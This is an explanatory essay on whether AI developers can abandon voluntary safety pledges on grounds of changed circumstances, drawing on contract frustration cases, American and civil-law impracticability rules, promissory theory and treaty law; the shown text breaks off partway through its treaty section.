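# Changed circumstances and efficient breach as grounds for abandoning AI safety pledges

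## What an AI safety pledge is and how a developer can get out of one

An AI safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer that it will take, or refrain from, some action to limit the risk from its systems. Large developers have made many such pledges since 2023. In July of that year, seven companies accepted voluntary commitments that the White House had drawn up with them. The list came to cover eight commitments and fifteen companies, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Companies made a second round of pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced a "frontier AI safety framework", which describes how they plan to test and control their most capable models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. In September 2026,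 six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump.

Developers have also withdrawn or weakened pledges. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review that found the leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. Developers who do this usually say that a rival is less careful, that the science has moved on, or that the requirement turned out to be impractical. Lawyers and philosophers have long asked whether such reasons release someone from a promise.

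### What developers have pledged

Most of the argument is about if-then commitments, which say that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work or release continues. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a 2023 proposal from an organization that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives the example of a model that tests show could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer must make sure that no user can get that help, and must secure the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) well enough that nobody can steal them. If it cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it cannot secure the weights, it stops developing further models with such capabilities until it can. This promise to stop, called the pause commitment, is the expensive part of the pledge.

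A promise not to build something applies without any triggering event. In its 2018 AI Principles, Google listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue, but it dropped that list in 2025. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reported that the Future of Life Institute found in its summer 2026 safety index that the industry was reversing its bans on military use.

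Other pledges concern resources or disclosure. In 2023, for instance, companies promised to publish more about what their models can and cannot do, as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted.

These pledges come under strain at different times. A company that has promised to publish something takes on a small burden with every release, and outsiders can see whether it has kept its promise. An if-then commitment demands little while no model is near the threshold. The full burden falls at once, when a valuable model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not ready. The developer then also has the strongest motive to conclude that circumstances have changed.

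### Promise, intention or policy

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Introduction*, defines a promise as an expression of intention made in such a way that the other party may justifiably understand it as a commitment. A statement of intention, by contrast, only reports what the speaker now plans to do. The speaker is free to change plans, but has lied if they never held the plan they announced. An internal policy published for information shows outsiders the rules a company currently gives its staff, but gives them no claim that the rules will stay the same.

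Philosophers also distinguish promising from stating an intention. T. M. Scanlon's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), bases the duty to keep a promise on assurance. Roughly, if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants assurance and intending to provide it, and both of them know all this, then A must do it unless B consents otherwise or some special justification exists. Joseph Raz and others add that merely stating an intention is too weak a ground for the expectations that go with a promise.

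But the documents developers publish fit all of these descriptions. In the passages of the Seoul commitments quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google just promised to halt AI development*, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds, which is worded as a promise. The same text carries a caveat that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", which sounds more like a plan. The frameworks that companies went on to publish look like policies, which each company edits and reissues. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sounds like both a plan and a promise when it says that "Companies intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until regulation takes over.

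The wording of the frameworks often favors the weaker readings. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and concluded that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for a company's own work on risk than as ways to hold it to account. Recent announcements are no easier to classify. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive announced the pause in an essay (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A statement that a company has paused describes its conduct, and whether the company owes it to anyone to continue the pause depends on what assurance came with the statement.

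A developer cannot decide whether a document is a commitment just by labeling it a "policy". The Restatement's test is what the audience could justifiably understand, and a company that presents its policy to legislators, recruits and customers as a reason to trust the company has given them grounds to understand it as a commitment. Each sentence should probably be assessed separately, because one framework can contain both a firm promise about weight security and a vague aspiration about alignment research.

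### Why most pledges are not contracts

The Restatement defines a contract as a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy. The promisor makes the promise to the promisee, and anyone else who would gain from performance is a beneficiary. Breach is failure to perform when performance is due. The usual remedy is money damages. Courts most often aim for expectation damages, which put the promisee in the position it would have been in if the promisor had performed. Reliance is what the promisee did because it believed the promise, such as turning down another offer. Lon Fuller and William Perdue argued in the 1930s that the damages courts actually award are best understood as a measure of the harm caused by reliance.

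Under the common law, a promise traditionally needs consideration, meaning something given in exchange, to be enforceable. Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises* reproduces the Restatement's rule that the parties must have bargained for it. A hospital gives consideration when it pays for a model on condition that the developer tests it in a certain way. The public gives nothing in exchange for a safety framework, and the developer did not ask it for anything.

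There are other obstacles to enforcing a pledge as a contract. Under another Restatement rule, printed in Open Casebook's *Formation*, parties need not intend to be legally bound, but a stated intention that a promise not affect legal relations may prevent a contract from forming. Many pledges are labeled "voluntary", which at least suggests such an intention. There is also no obvious plaintiff, and even a sympathetic court would struggle to calculate the damages that would put the public in the position it would have been in if the developer had paused as promised.

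An ordinary pledge is not a contract, but there are still some legal routes to enforcing it. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration because the promisee reasonably relied on it, though a plaintiff would have to show a definite promise and real reliance. Four days after the 2023 White House announcement, a law firm argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could enforce the commitments. Some newer statutes also penalize a developer for breaching its own published framework.

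A pledge that is not a contract can still have moral force. A friend who promises to help you move house has made no contract, but still does wrong by staying at home. President Trump called the September 2026 commitments "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the signing came with no enforcement mechanism. Commitments can be morally binding without enforcement, but whether these are depends partly on what makes promises binding.

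On Scanlon's view, a pledge binds if the developer meant to assure people who wanted assurance, and much of what developers publish on safety seems to have that aim. Judith Jarvis Thomson's view is more demanding. She holds that a promise invites others to rely on it, and that breaking it wrongs them only if they suffer some loss. Breaking a pledge would therefore wrong a legislator who dropped a bill because the companies had promised to act, if the gap left by the bill did harm, but not a newspaper reader who merely felt reassured. A pledge may also bind in the way an oath does. Kyle Fruh holds that an oath creates an obligation even though the person who swears it owes it to no one in particular, and a pledge to humanity at large looks more like an oath than like a promise to a friend.

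On accounts that base the duty to keep a promise on expectation, it is hard to say why Scanlon's "profligate pal" is bound by his next promise, since he has broken so many that nobody expects him to keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* put average performance on the 2023 commitments at about 53%. If a poor record lowers expectations, and lower expectations weaken the duty, then a developer could loosen its obligations by neglecting them. Most people would reject that result, which is a reason not to rest the whole case for keeping pledges on public expectations.

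### Five ways out

A developer that wants to stop doing what it pledged can try one of five routes:

1. It can point to a condition written into the pledge, as a signatory of the 2023 White House commitments could once regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.
2. It can use a power to amend that it reserved, as when a company issues a new version of its framework with a higher capability threshold.
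3. It can obtain release from the promisee, as when a government testing institute tells a developer that it no longer needs the early access it was promised.
4. It can claim that changed circumstances excuse it, as when the only laboratory able to run a promised test has closed.
5. It can admit the breach and defend it by its results, as when a developer trains through a promised pause because it believes the world is safer with a careful company in the lead.

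A developer that relies on a condition in its pledge needs no special doctrine, because it is following the pledge's terms. Any dispute is about whether the condition has occurred. Such escape clauses can be strict. METR proposed one that would let a developer continue scaling when rivals race ahead, if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted other means of prevention, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI later wrote its own competitor clause. A clause like METR's has some value as a restraint because it makes the exit visible and embarrassing.

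Another familiar way out of a promise is the promisee's consent. Roth's *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* treats the promisee's special position to release the promisor as a distinctive feature of promising. For a public pledge, that consent is hard to get because no regulator or customer speaks for everyone who bears the risk. The developer cannot consent on the public's behalf, since it would then be bound only to itself. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a person bound only to himself is not bound at all, because "he that can bind, can release".

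A developer can also reserve the power to amend its pledge. The audience can read that reservation from the start, but a power without limits threatens to make the pledge meaningless. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when its maker keeps a choice that frees it from any real obligation. WilmerHale's *Blockbuster 'Illusory' Contract Re-Ignites Concerns over Enforceability of Online User Agreements* describes a case in which a customer sued the video-rental chain Blockbuster for broadcasting rental titles to customers' Facebook friends. Blockbuster tried to send the dispute to arbitration under its user agreement. The court refused because Blockbuster had kept the right to change the agreement "at any time, and at its sole discretion". A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), as did a Virginia federal court in a case involving an online retailer,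 which Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Arbitration Clause Rendered Illusory and Unenforceable by Unilateral Amendment Clause* (2024) reported.

The analogy is limited because the company that had reserved the power in these cases was also the one trying to enforce the clause, so a finding that its promise was illusory hurt it. A developer loses nothing if its pledge is found illusory, since it is then free to do as it likes and has already benefited from whatever trust the pledge earned.

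The cases also show how to limit a power to amend so that the promise still binds. In several decisions listed in Midpage's *Peleg v. Neiman Marcus Group*, the clause survived because of limits such as a duty of good faith or a rule that changes apply only to future claims. By the same reasoning, a developer could fairly revise a threshold while no model is near it, but revising it after a model has crossed the threshold, to avoid the pause, is closer to changing the arbitration terms once the customer has sued. METR asked for something similar in 2023, when it wrote that policy changes should not happen in a rushed or opaque way. Practice has fallen short of this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes laboratories revising their commitments unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues observed that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell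 legitimate adaptation from retreat.

Excuse and justified breach are harder, because the developer has to appeal to something outside the text of the pledge and without anyone's consent. A developer with an excuse says that it has not broken its pledge, while one that defends a breach by its results concedes that it has, and so may still owe an admission or some form of repair. Against excuses, Hobbes held that only a new fact arising after the agreement can void it, since whatever failed to stop a man from promising "ought not to be admitted as a hindrance of performing". By that standard, competition between AI developers would not void a pledge made in 2023, because it was already well known. Against justified breach, the philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that nobody would trust promises if everyone knew that promisors would reconsider the consequences when the time came to perform.

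The dispute over abandoned safety pledges is therefore mostly about which changes free a developer from a pledge when no clause lets it out and there is no promisee it could ask to release it. It is also about who decides whether a change qualifies. Hobbes thought that agreements resting on trust fail when the parties judge "the justnesse of their own fears", and a developer that judges its own claim of changed circumstances is in that position.

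## How contract law excuses a promise when circumstances change

Parties to commercial contracts often claim that changed circumstances have freed them from a promise, and judges have developed rules for deciding when they are right. Most safety pledges are not contracts, so these rules do not bind an AI developer. But the rules still help distinguish a promise that has lost its basis from one that the promisor merely regrets.

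Under English law, a person who contracts unconditionally to do something lawful must generally do it or pay damages, even if an unforeseen accident has made it much harder or impossible. Justice Blackburn restated this rule in the Queen's Bench case *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), then made the exception that grew into the modern doctrine of frustration.

### The music hall and the coronation

The defendants in *Taylor* had agreed to let the plaintiffs use a London music hall and its gardens for concerts and fetes on four days in the summer of 1861, at £100 a day. Before the first concert, a fire that was nobody's fault destroyed the hall. The plaintiffs sued for what they had spent on advertising and preparation. The contract did not mention fire. Blackburn reasoned that both sides must have known from the start that the concerts could not happen without the hall, so he read into the contract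 an implied condition that the hall would continue to exist. This condition excused the defendants from providing the hall and the plaintiffs from paying for it, and left the plaintiffs to bear their own wasted costs.

Blackburn drew on older authorities about people and animals. A painter who goes blind may not have to finish the picture, and a borrower does not have to return a horse that dies through no fault of the borrower. But a ferryman who promised to carry a horse safely across the water had to pay when it drowned, because he had overloaded the boat. The exception also does not excuse a promisor who guaranteed that the thing the contract depended on would still exist.

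In *Taylor* the fire made performance impossible. Forty years later, in *Krell v Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal considered a contract that both sides could still perform but that one of them no longer saw any point in performing. C. S. Henry had noticed an announcement in the windows of Paul Krell's flat on Pall Mall offering a view of Edward VII's coronation processions. He agreed to pay £75 to use the rooms on June 26 and 27, 1902, in the daytime only, and paid £25 in advance. The letters that made up the contract did not mention the coronation. When the King fell ill and the processions did not take place on those days, Henry refused to pay the remaining £50.

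Krell's lawyers argued that Henry had bought the right to look out of a window and had taken the risk that there would be nothing to see. The court disagreed and excused Henry. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams thought a judge should ask what the foundation of the contract was, whether something had prevented its performance, and whether the parties could reasonably have had that event in mind when they made the contract. He found that the procession was the foundation of this contract for both men, since Krell had offered the rooms for their view of it.

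The same court reached the opposite result in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903). Hutton had hired the steamship *Cynthia* for June 28 and 29, 1902, to take passengers to see the royal naval review at Spithead and to cruise around the fleet, according to LawTeacher's *Herne Bay Steam Boat Co v Hutton* (2018). The King's illness also led to the review's cancellation, and Hutton refused to pay the balance of the hire. The court held him to the contract because the fleet was still at Spithead and because showing people the review was Hutton's own purpose, not the foundation of the contract.

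Vaughan Williams explained the distinction with the example of a passenger who hires a cab to Epsom on Derby Day at a high price. If the race is called off, the passenger must still pay, because any cab would have done and the driver had no interest in why the passenger was going. In the High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), a case about a lease and Brexit, Mr Justice Marcus Smith turned this into a more general test, which is to imagine the price lowered to what the parties would have agreed had they known what was coming. Hutton and the cab passenger would then have nothing to complain about, which shows that they had only made a bad bargain. A lower price would not have solved Henry's problem, because he still would not have had the view he hired the room for.

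The judges in *Krell* knew that this distinction was a fine one. Lord Justice Romer agreed with the result "with some doubt". He thought the parties might have considered that the processions might not happen, or that Henry might have accepted that risk. People who pay a high price for a view of a single event presumably know that events are sometimes canceled. *Krell* is therefore a weak precedent for a promisor who knew of a general risk but did not expect it to happen.

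### When performance only costs more

Most promisors who want to get out of a contract can still perform it, and the contract still serves its purpose, but they complain that performance now costs far more than they expected. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban DC* (1956), a building firm had agreed to build 78 houses in eight months for a fixed sum. Because of a labour shortage that was neither side's fault, the job took 22 months. The firm argued that the contract had ended and that the council owed it the value of the work, which was more than the fixed price. The House of Lords held that the contract was still in force.

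The builders had foreseen the risk of a labor shortage. According to isurv's *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban District Council*, they had attached a letter to their tender that made it subject to adequate supplies of labor. The letter did not become part of the contract they signed, so the risk they had tried to pass to the council stayed with them.

Lord Radcliffe restated the doctrine in this case, saying that frustration occurs when neither party is at fault and changed circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract". A promisor in that position can truthfully say "It was not this that I promised to do." The builder could not say this, because building the 78 houses slowly and at a loss was still the work it had agreed to do.

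His restatement moved the law away from Blackburn's implied condition, though judges had never agreed on one basis for the doctrine. *Frustration of Contract*, a note on *Davis*, criticized the judges' "vast number of different opinions". Blackburn's approach requires a judge to work out what the parties would have said if someone had raised the possibility of the event during negotiations. In a later case about a warehouse lease, Lord Hailsham admitted that he had "not the least idea" what the parties there would have said. The approach also gives a promisor an easy excuse, because it can always insist that it would never have agreed had it known. Under Radcliffe's test, the judge instead compares what the promisor undertook with what it would now have to do, and outsiders can check both.

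In *Tsakiroglou and Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH* (1961), a seller had agreed to ship 300 tonnes of Sudanese groundnuts to Hamburg in November or December 1956. The Suez Canal closed on November 2 and did not reopen until April. The seller could have sent the cargo around the Cape of Good Hope, a much longer and more expensive voyage, but shipped nothing and claimed that the contract was at an end. The law report, in Trans-Lex's *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH* (1962), lists two points in dispute: whether the Cape route would be a radically different performance, and whether the parties must have contracted on the basis that the canal would stay open. The House of Lords ruled against the seller. Groundnuts would survive the longer trip, and extra difficulty or cost is not enough for frustration, according to the summary in *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH*.

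The result might have been different if the groundnuts would have rotted on the way around the Cape, because the buyer would then have received something other than what the seller had promised. Extra cost or delay can be evidence that performance has changed in kind, but the promisor still has to show the change.

### When the promisor made the choice

A promisor cannot rely on an event it brought about to excuse its failure to perform. Lawyers call such an event self-induced frustration, and English courts apply the idea broadly. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V.* (1990), usually known as *The Super Servant Two*. Wijsmüller had agreed to carry Lauritzen's drilling rig on one of two barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It assigned *Super Servant Two* to the job and committed the other barge to other customers. *Super Servant Two*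 then sank.

Wijsmüller argued that the sinking had frustrated the contract. The court disagreed, because Wijsmüller could still have used *Super Servant One*, although it would probably have had to break contracts with other customers. As Smith explained in *Canary Wharf*, the result did not depend on carelessness. Keeping both barges busy was reasonable, but Wijsmüller had chosen to operate without spare capacity and could not pass the cost of that choice to Lauritzen.

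The court was following a 1935 decision about fishing licenses. A company operated five trawlers, including the *St Cuthbert*, which it had chartered from another firm. Each trawler needed a license to fish with a certain kind of net. The government offered the company three licenses and let it choose the boats. The company left out the *St Cuthbert*, then claimed that the lack of a license had frustrated the charter. The judges rejected the claim because the company could have licensed the *St Cuthbert*, and they did not ask why it had preferred the other boats.

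*Baily v De Crespigny* (1869) had a different outcome. A landlord had promised his tenant that nobody would build on a neighboring piece of land. A railway company then took the land under powers granted by Parliament and built a station on it. The court excused the landlord because he had not chosen to part with the land and could not make the railway company keep his promise. It excused him only from that promise, and the rest of the lease continued. A promisor excused from one commitment in a document may therefore still be bound by all the others.

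Some lawyers think the English rule on self-induced frustration is too harsh. *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses* criticized the trial judge's ruling in the *Super Servant Two* litigation, arguing that a supplier who loses part of its stock would be liable to whichever customers it could not serve, however it divided the rest. The usual advice is to write a force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse performance. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration* took the appeal as proof of how valuable a well-drafted clause can be. Courts are strict about excuses missing from a contract partly because the promisor could have included them. For safety pledges, the equivalent of a force majeure clause is an escape clause.

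### Brexit and the description of the event

The *Canary Wharf* case involved most of these points. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency, an EU body then based in London, committed to a 25-year lease of new headquarters. It asked for a break clause, which would have let it leave early, but the landlord refused and gave it rent incentives instead. In August 2017, after the United Kingdom voted to leave the EU, the agency wrote that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. A 2018 EU regulation then required it to move to Amsterdam. The agency complained that it would be paying for two headquarters until 2039. One of its officials put the London rent and service charges at about €17.7 million in 2017, roughly 14% of its staff budget.

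Smith used an approach Lord Justice Rix set out in 2007. A judge considers the terms of the contract, its context, what both parties knew and expected about risk, the nature of the event and the prospects for performance afterward, and then checks whether the result is just. Rix stressed that expense and delay alone are not enough to excuse a promise, and that there must be a "break in identity" between the performance the parties contemplated and the performance now due.

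The agency did well on foreseeability. Smith found that in 2011 Brexit was foreseeable only as a theoretical possibility, and he drew no conclusion from the parties' failure to provide for it. One law firm gave evidence that it first considered the issue in property deals in 2016. But Smith pointed out that what the agency called the withdrawal of the United Kingdom from the EU could equally be described as the agency having to leave its building for reasons beyond its control. The lease did provide for that: the agency could transfer the lease or sublet the building on strict conditions, and it would have to keep paying if it found nobody to take the space.

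Smith also rejected the argument that the two sides had shared a purpose that Brexit defeated. The agency wanted a tailor-made headquarters at a low rent, the landlord wanted a reliable income for 25 years, and they had bargained hard against each other. He compared the dispute to an older case in which wartime rules barred an Austrian tenant from living in his seaside flat. The tenant still owed rent because he could sublet the flat or lend it to friends. A legal ban on using a property would frustrate a lease only if it removed substantially all of the tenant's benefit.

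Smith added that even if the lease had been frustrated, he would have treated the frustration as self-induced, since the EU had ordered the move and could have made better arrangements for winding down the London office. This reasoning, which he did not need to reach his decision, is less convincing because it attributes the government's choices to its tenant agency. The lease ultimately worked as written. The European Medicines Agency announced in *EMA confirms WeWork as new sub-tenant for 30 Churchill Place* that WeWork would take all of the space until 2039, and Out-Law News (2019) reported that the agency had withdrawn its appeal.

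The point about description applies well beyond leases. Almost any event is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. A promisor who wants an excuse therefore has a reason to describe the event in detail ("this rival released this model in this month"), and the promisee has a reason to describe it broadly ("a rival got ahead"). Smith solved this by looking for the description under which the parties had dealt with the risk when they made the contract.

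### The American rules

American law covers similar ground with written tests that have separate elements. Section 261 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* discharges a party's duty to perform on the ground of impracticability, a lower bar than strict impossibility. A party who relies on it must show that:

- the event happened after the contract was made;
- the event made performance impracticable;
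- the party was not at fault;
- both sides had made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen.

Even then, a party is not excused if the contract's language or the circumstances indicate otherwise, for example because it guaranteed that it would perform no matter what happened.

"Impracticable" means more than inconvenient. The official comments give extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury or loss as examples. A party is also expected to make reasonable efforts to overcome obstacles before claiming the excuse. Higher wages or material prices do not qualify unless they go well beyond the normal range, because a fixed price is meant to cover that kind of risk.

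The "basic assumption" element limits this excuse, because most of the assumptions people make when they sign a contract do not count as basic. Under the comments to section 261, the continuation of existing market conditions, or of a party's financial situation, is ordinarily not a basic assumption, so market shifts alone do not usually excuse a party. A fixed-price wheat contract, for example, still binds the seller if the price of wheat doubles and the buyer if it halves.

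Section 265 is the American version of *Krell v Henry*. It keeps the elements of the impracticability rule but replaces impracticability with the substantial frustration of a party's principal purpose. The comments again set a high standard. The purpose must be so completely the basis of the contract that, as both parties understand, the transaction would make little sense without it. Reduced profit, or even a loss, is not enough.

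Section 266 of the Restatement separately covers facts that already existed when the promise was made. A party may have an excuse if such a fact made performance impracticable or pointless from the beginning and the party had no reason to know of it. The rule matters for anyone who relies on new evidence, because that evidence may reveal a fact that predates the promise. For example, a laboratory might discover in 2026 that a test it promised in 2023 could never have measured what it was supposed to measure. Its excuse would then depend on whether it had reason to know this in 2023.

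For sales of goods, most American states have adopted section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial statute. The section excuses a seller's delay or failure to deliver if an event whose absence was a basic assumption of the contract has made performance impracticable. Good-faith compliance with a government order can also excuse the seller, even if the order later proves invalid. According to the section's official comment, a rise or collapse in market prices is not an excuse, but a severe shortage caused by war, embargo or the unexpected shutdown of a major source of supply may be.

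The section also requires an excused seller to notify buyers promptly and, if the event affects only part of its capacity, to divide what is left among its customers in a fair and reasonable way. This avoids the result that troubled critics of *The Super Servant Two*, because a seller who shares out a shortage fairly is not in breach to those who get less. It also means that a seller may not stop performing altogether just because full performance has become impracticable. By analogy, a developer that lost half of its testing staff would have an argument for testing less, but not for giving up testing.

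American judges hold parties firmly to fixed prices, as a federal appeals court did in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986). An electric utility had agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years. The price rose under the contract's terms from $24 to $44 a ton, while the utility found it could buy electricity for less than it cost to generate. Its regulator also pressed it to buy the cheaper power. The court held the utility to the contract because a buyer who agrees to a fixed or minimum price takes the risk that the market will fall. It saw no reason to shift that risk back to the seller after the market fell.

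### Adapting the promise instead of ending it

In English law, if the test for frustration is met, the contract ends automatically for both sides, and if it is not, every obligation continues. Smith quoted Lord Justice Bingham, who explained in *The Super Servant Two* that courts keep the doctrine within "very narrow limits" because it ends the contract. Several legal systems based on civil codes give judges a milder option and can therefore set a lower threshold.

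French law was once stricter than English law. In 1876 France's highest court refused to raise an irrigation fee set in the sixteenth century, although it no longer came close to covering the canal's upkeep. Article 1195 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, reversed that position. If an unforeseeable change of circumstances makes performance excessively onerous for a party that had not accepted the risk, that party can ask the other to renegotiate, but must continue to perform in the meantime. If the talks fail, the parties can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a judge to adapt it. If they cannot agree on either within a reasonable time, either party can ask the judge to revise or end the contract.

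German courts developed a similar doctrine in response to the inflation that followed the First World War, and it has been part of the German Civil Code, as section 313, since 2002. A party can demand adjustment of the contract if the circumstances on which it was based have changed significantly, the parties would not have made the same contract had they foreseen the change, and holding that party to the original terms would be unreasonable. Whether it would be unreasonable depends partly on how the contract or the law distributes the risk. Section 313 also applies when important beliefs the parties shared turn out to have been false. A party can withdraw only if adjustment is impossible or one side cannot reasonably be expected to accept it.

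The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, call such a situation hardship. Under article 6.2.2, an event must fundamentally alter the balance of the contract, either because performance costs one party more or because what it receives is worth less. The event must also meet four conditions:

- it happened, or the disadvantaged party learned of it, after the contract was concluded;
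- that party could not reasonably have taken it into account at the time;
- it was beyond that party's control;
- that party had not assumed the risk.

The next article lets the party request renegotiation, but the request does not in itself entitle it to stop performing.

These rules accept higher cost as a ground for relief, which English judges refused to do in *Davis* and *Tsakiroglou*, but the promisor usually gets a modified obligation rather than a release. This model is attractive to someone who thinks a safety pledge has become impractical, because an unworkable test in the pledge can be replaced with a better one. But renegotiation needs another party who can accept or refuse the new terms. A developer that rewrites its own framework without consulting anyone avoids the check that makes adaptation fair in French or German law. The duty to keep performing during the talks is easier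 to apply to safety pledges, because a developer can follow the old version of its pledge while outsiders comment on a proposed replacement.

### Who should bear the loss

All of these rules leave judges some discretion, especially over what counts as a basic assumption. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield proposed an economic way to exercise it in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977). They treated a contract as partly a way to distribute risk. If the parties did not say who would bear a particular risk, a court should assign it to the party who could have borne it at lower cost, since sensible parties would have agreed to that if they had discussed it. They called this party the superior risk bearer. The court should excuse the promisor if the promisee is the superior risk bearer, and otherwise treat non-performance as a breach.

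A party can be the superior risk bearer because it could have prevented the event at a reasonable cost. If neither party could have, the court should ask which could have insured against the event more cheaply. That depends on who could better estimate the event's likelihood, who could better estimate the damage it would do, and who could spread the loss, either by buying a policy or by having many similar deals that would not all go wrong at once.

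Posner later became a judge and, in his opinion in the Indiana coal case, illustrated the idea with a farmer who sells a crop in advance to a grain elevator. If blight destroys the crop, courts usually excuse the farmer. The farmer already had every reason to prevent blight, so it probably could not have been prevented, and the elevator buys from many farms that will not all suffer blight in the same season.

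The account fits several of the English cases. A building firm knows more than a local council about the supply of bricklayers, so the firm should bear the risk of a shortage, as it did in *Davis*. Wijsmüller was better placed than Lauritzen to keep a spare barge. The account also explains why market shifts do not excuse a party from its promise. A party that agrees to a fixed price has effectively insured the other side against those shifts.

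In harder cases the factors favor different parties. In *Taylor*, the defendants were better able to guard the music hall against fire, and probably to insure the building. But only the plaintiffs knew how much they had spent on advertising and would lose if the concerts were cancelled. A court could call either side the superior risk bearer. To avoid guessing, it would need to know what precautions and insurance would have cost each party at the time of the contract, and litigants rarely produce that evidence. The party that looks better able to bear a loss may also just be richer, and wealth was not Posner and Rosenfield's test.

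Courts can therefore rarely identify the superior risk bearer with confidence, and the idea works better as a check on other reasoning than as a separate rule. It is still useful where one side has a clear advantage. A developer that promises to test its own models knows far more than the public about how long the tests will take and what they will cost, so on Posner and Rosenfield's account it should bear the risk that testing is slower or more expensive than it expected.

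### Five questions for a claim of changed circumstances

The English, American and civil-law rules differ in their remedies and in how much hardship they require, but they share most of their conditions. Readers can use five questions covering those conditions to test any developer's claim that a change has excused it from a pledge. The claim is strong only if the answer is "yes" to the first, second and fourth questions and "no" to the third and fifth.

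1. **Did the event come after the promise?** The fire in *Taylor* did. If the fact is older than the promise and only the knowledge of it is new, the promisor must also show that it had no reason to know.
2. **Was the absence of the event a basic assumption of the promise?** Both sides in *Krell* took the procession for granted. A promisor's private hopes do not count, and neither, ordinarily, does the expectation that market conditions will stay the same.
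3. **Did the promisor cause the event?** The promisor need not have been careless. In *The Super Servant Two* it was enough that the carrier had committed its other barge elsewhere.
4. **Does the event defeat performance or its purpose, and not merely raise the cost?** The builders in *Davis* and the groundnut seller in *Tsakiroglou* failed here. Under the civil-law rules, an extreme rise in cost can justify a modified promise, and only sometimes an end to it.
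5. **Did the promisor take on the risk, openly or because it was foreseeable?** A promisor can accept a risk in the text, as the European Medicines Agency did when it signed a lease that provided for its departure. It may also have accepted a risk that it could easily see and chose not to mention, though courts treat foreseeability as a matter of degree, and a remote possibility counts for little.

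## Changed circumstances in treaties and in public declarations by states

The idea that a promise binds only while circumstances stay the same is much older than the English cases on frustration. In *On Duties*, written in 44 BC, Cicero argued that if a man leaves his sword with you, goes mad and asks for it back, it would be wrong to return it. He also thought that someone who had agreed to support another man in court could stay away if his own son fell seriously ill. About a century later, Seneca stated a general rule that he could be held to his word only if everything was as it had been when he gave it. Minor changes did not release him, though. He would keep a promise to go out to dinner if it was cold, but not if it was snowing.

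Thomas Aquinas quoted Seneca's rule in the thirteenth century to explain when a person is excused for not keeping a promise. In 1598 Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist who taught at Oxford, applied it to agreements between rulers, and it became known as *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing thus". In 1625, however, Hugo Grotius denied that promises generally depend on circumstances staying the same. He made an exception only where the existing state of affairs was clearly part of the sole reason for the promise.

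The opposing maxim, *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), comes from medieval church lawyers. States have tended to favor whichever maxim suited them. In 1870 Russia announced that it no longer accepted the clauses of an 1856 treaty that kept its warships out of the Black Sea. The other powers allowed the warships, but first they made Russia sign a declaration that no state can free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. Austria-Hungary also signed the declaration, but in 1908 it disregarded another treaty by annexing Bosnia, and the other powers eventually accepted the annexation.

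### The conditions in article 62

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969, gave the doctrine its modern form. In the text that Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), publishes, article 62 begins with a prohibition. A state may not use a change of circumstances as a ground for leaving a treaty unless:

- the change is fundamental, and affects circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty;
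- the parties did not foresee it;
- those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent;
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain to be performed.

The condition on foresight rules out only changes the parties did foresee, not all those they could have foreseen, which helps the promisor. The other conditions are harder to meet. A circumstance that mattered to only one side, like Hutton's plan to show passengers the naval review, was not a basis of the parties' consent. The change must also transform the obligation, and even a war or a revolution may leave a state owing exactly what it owed before.

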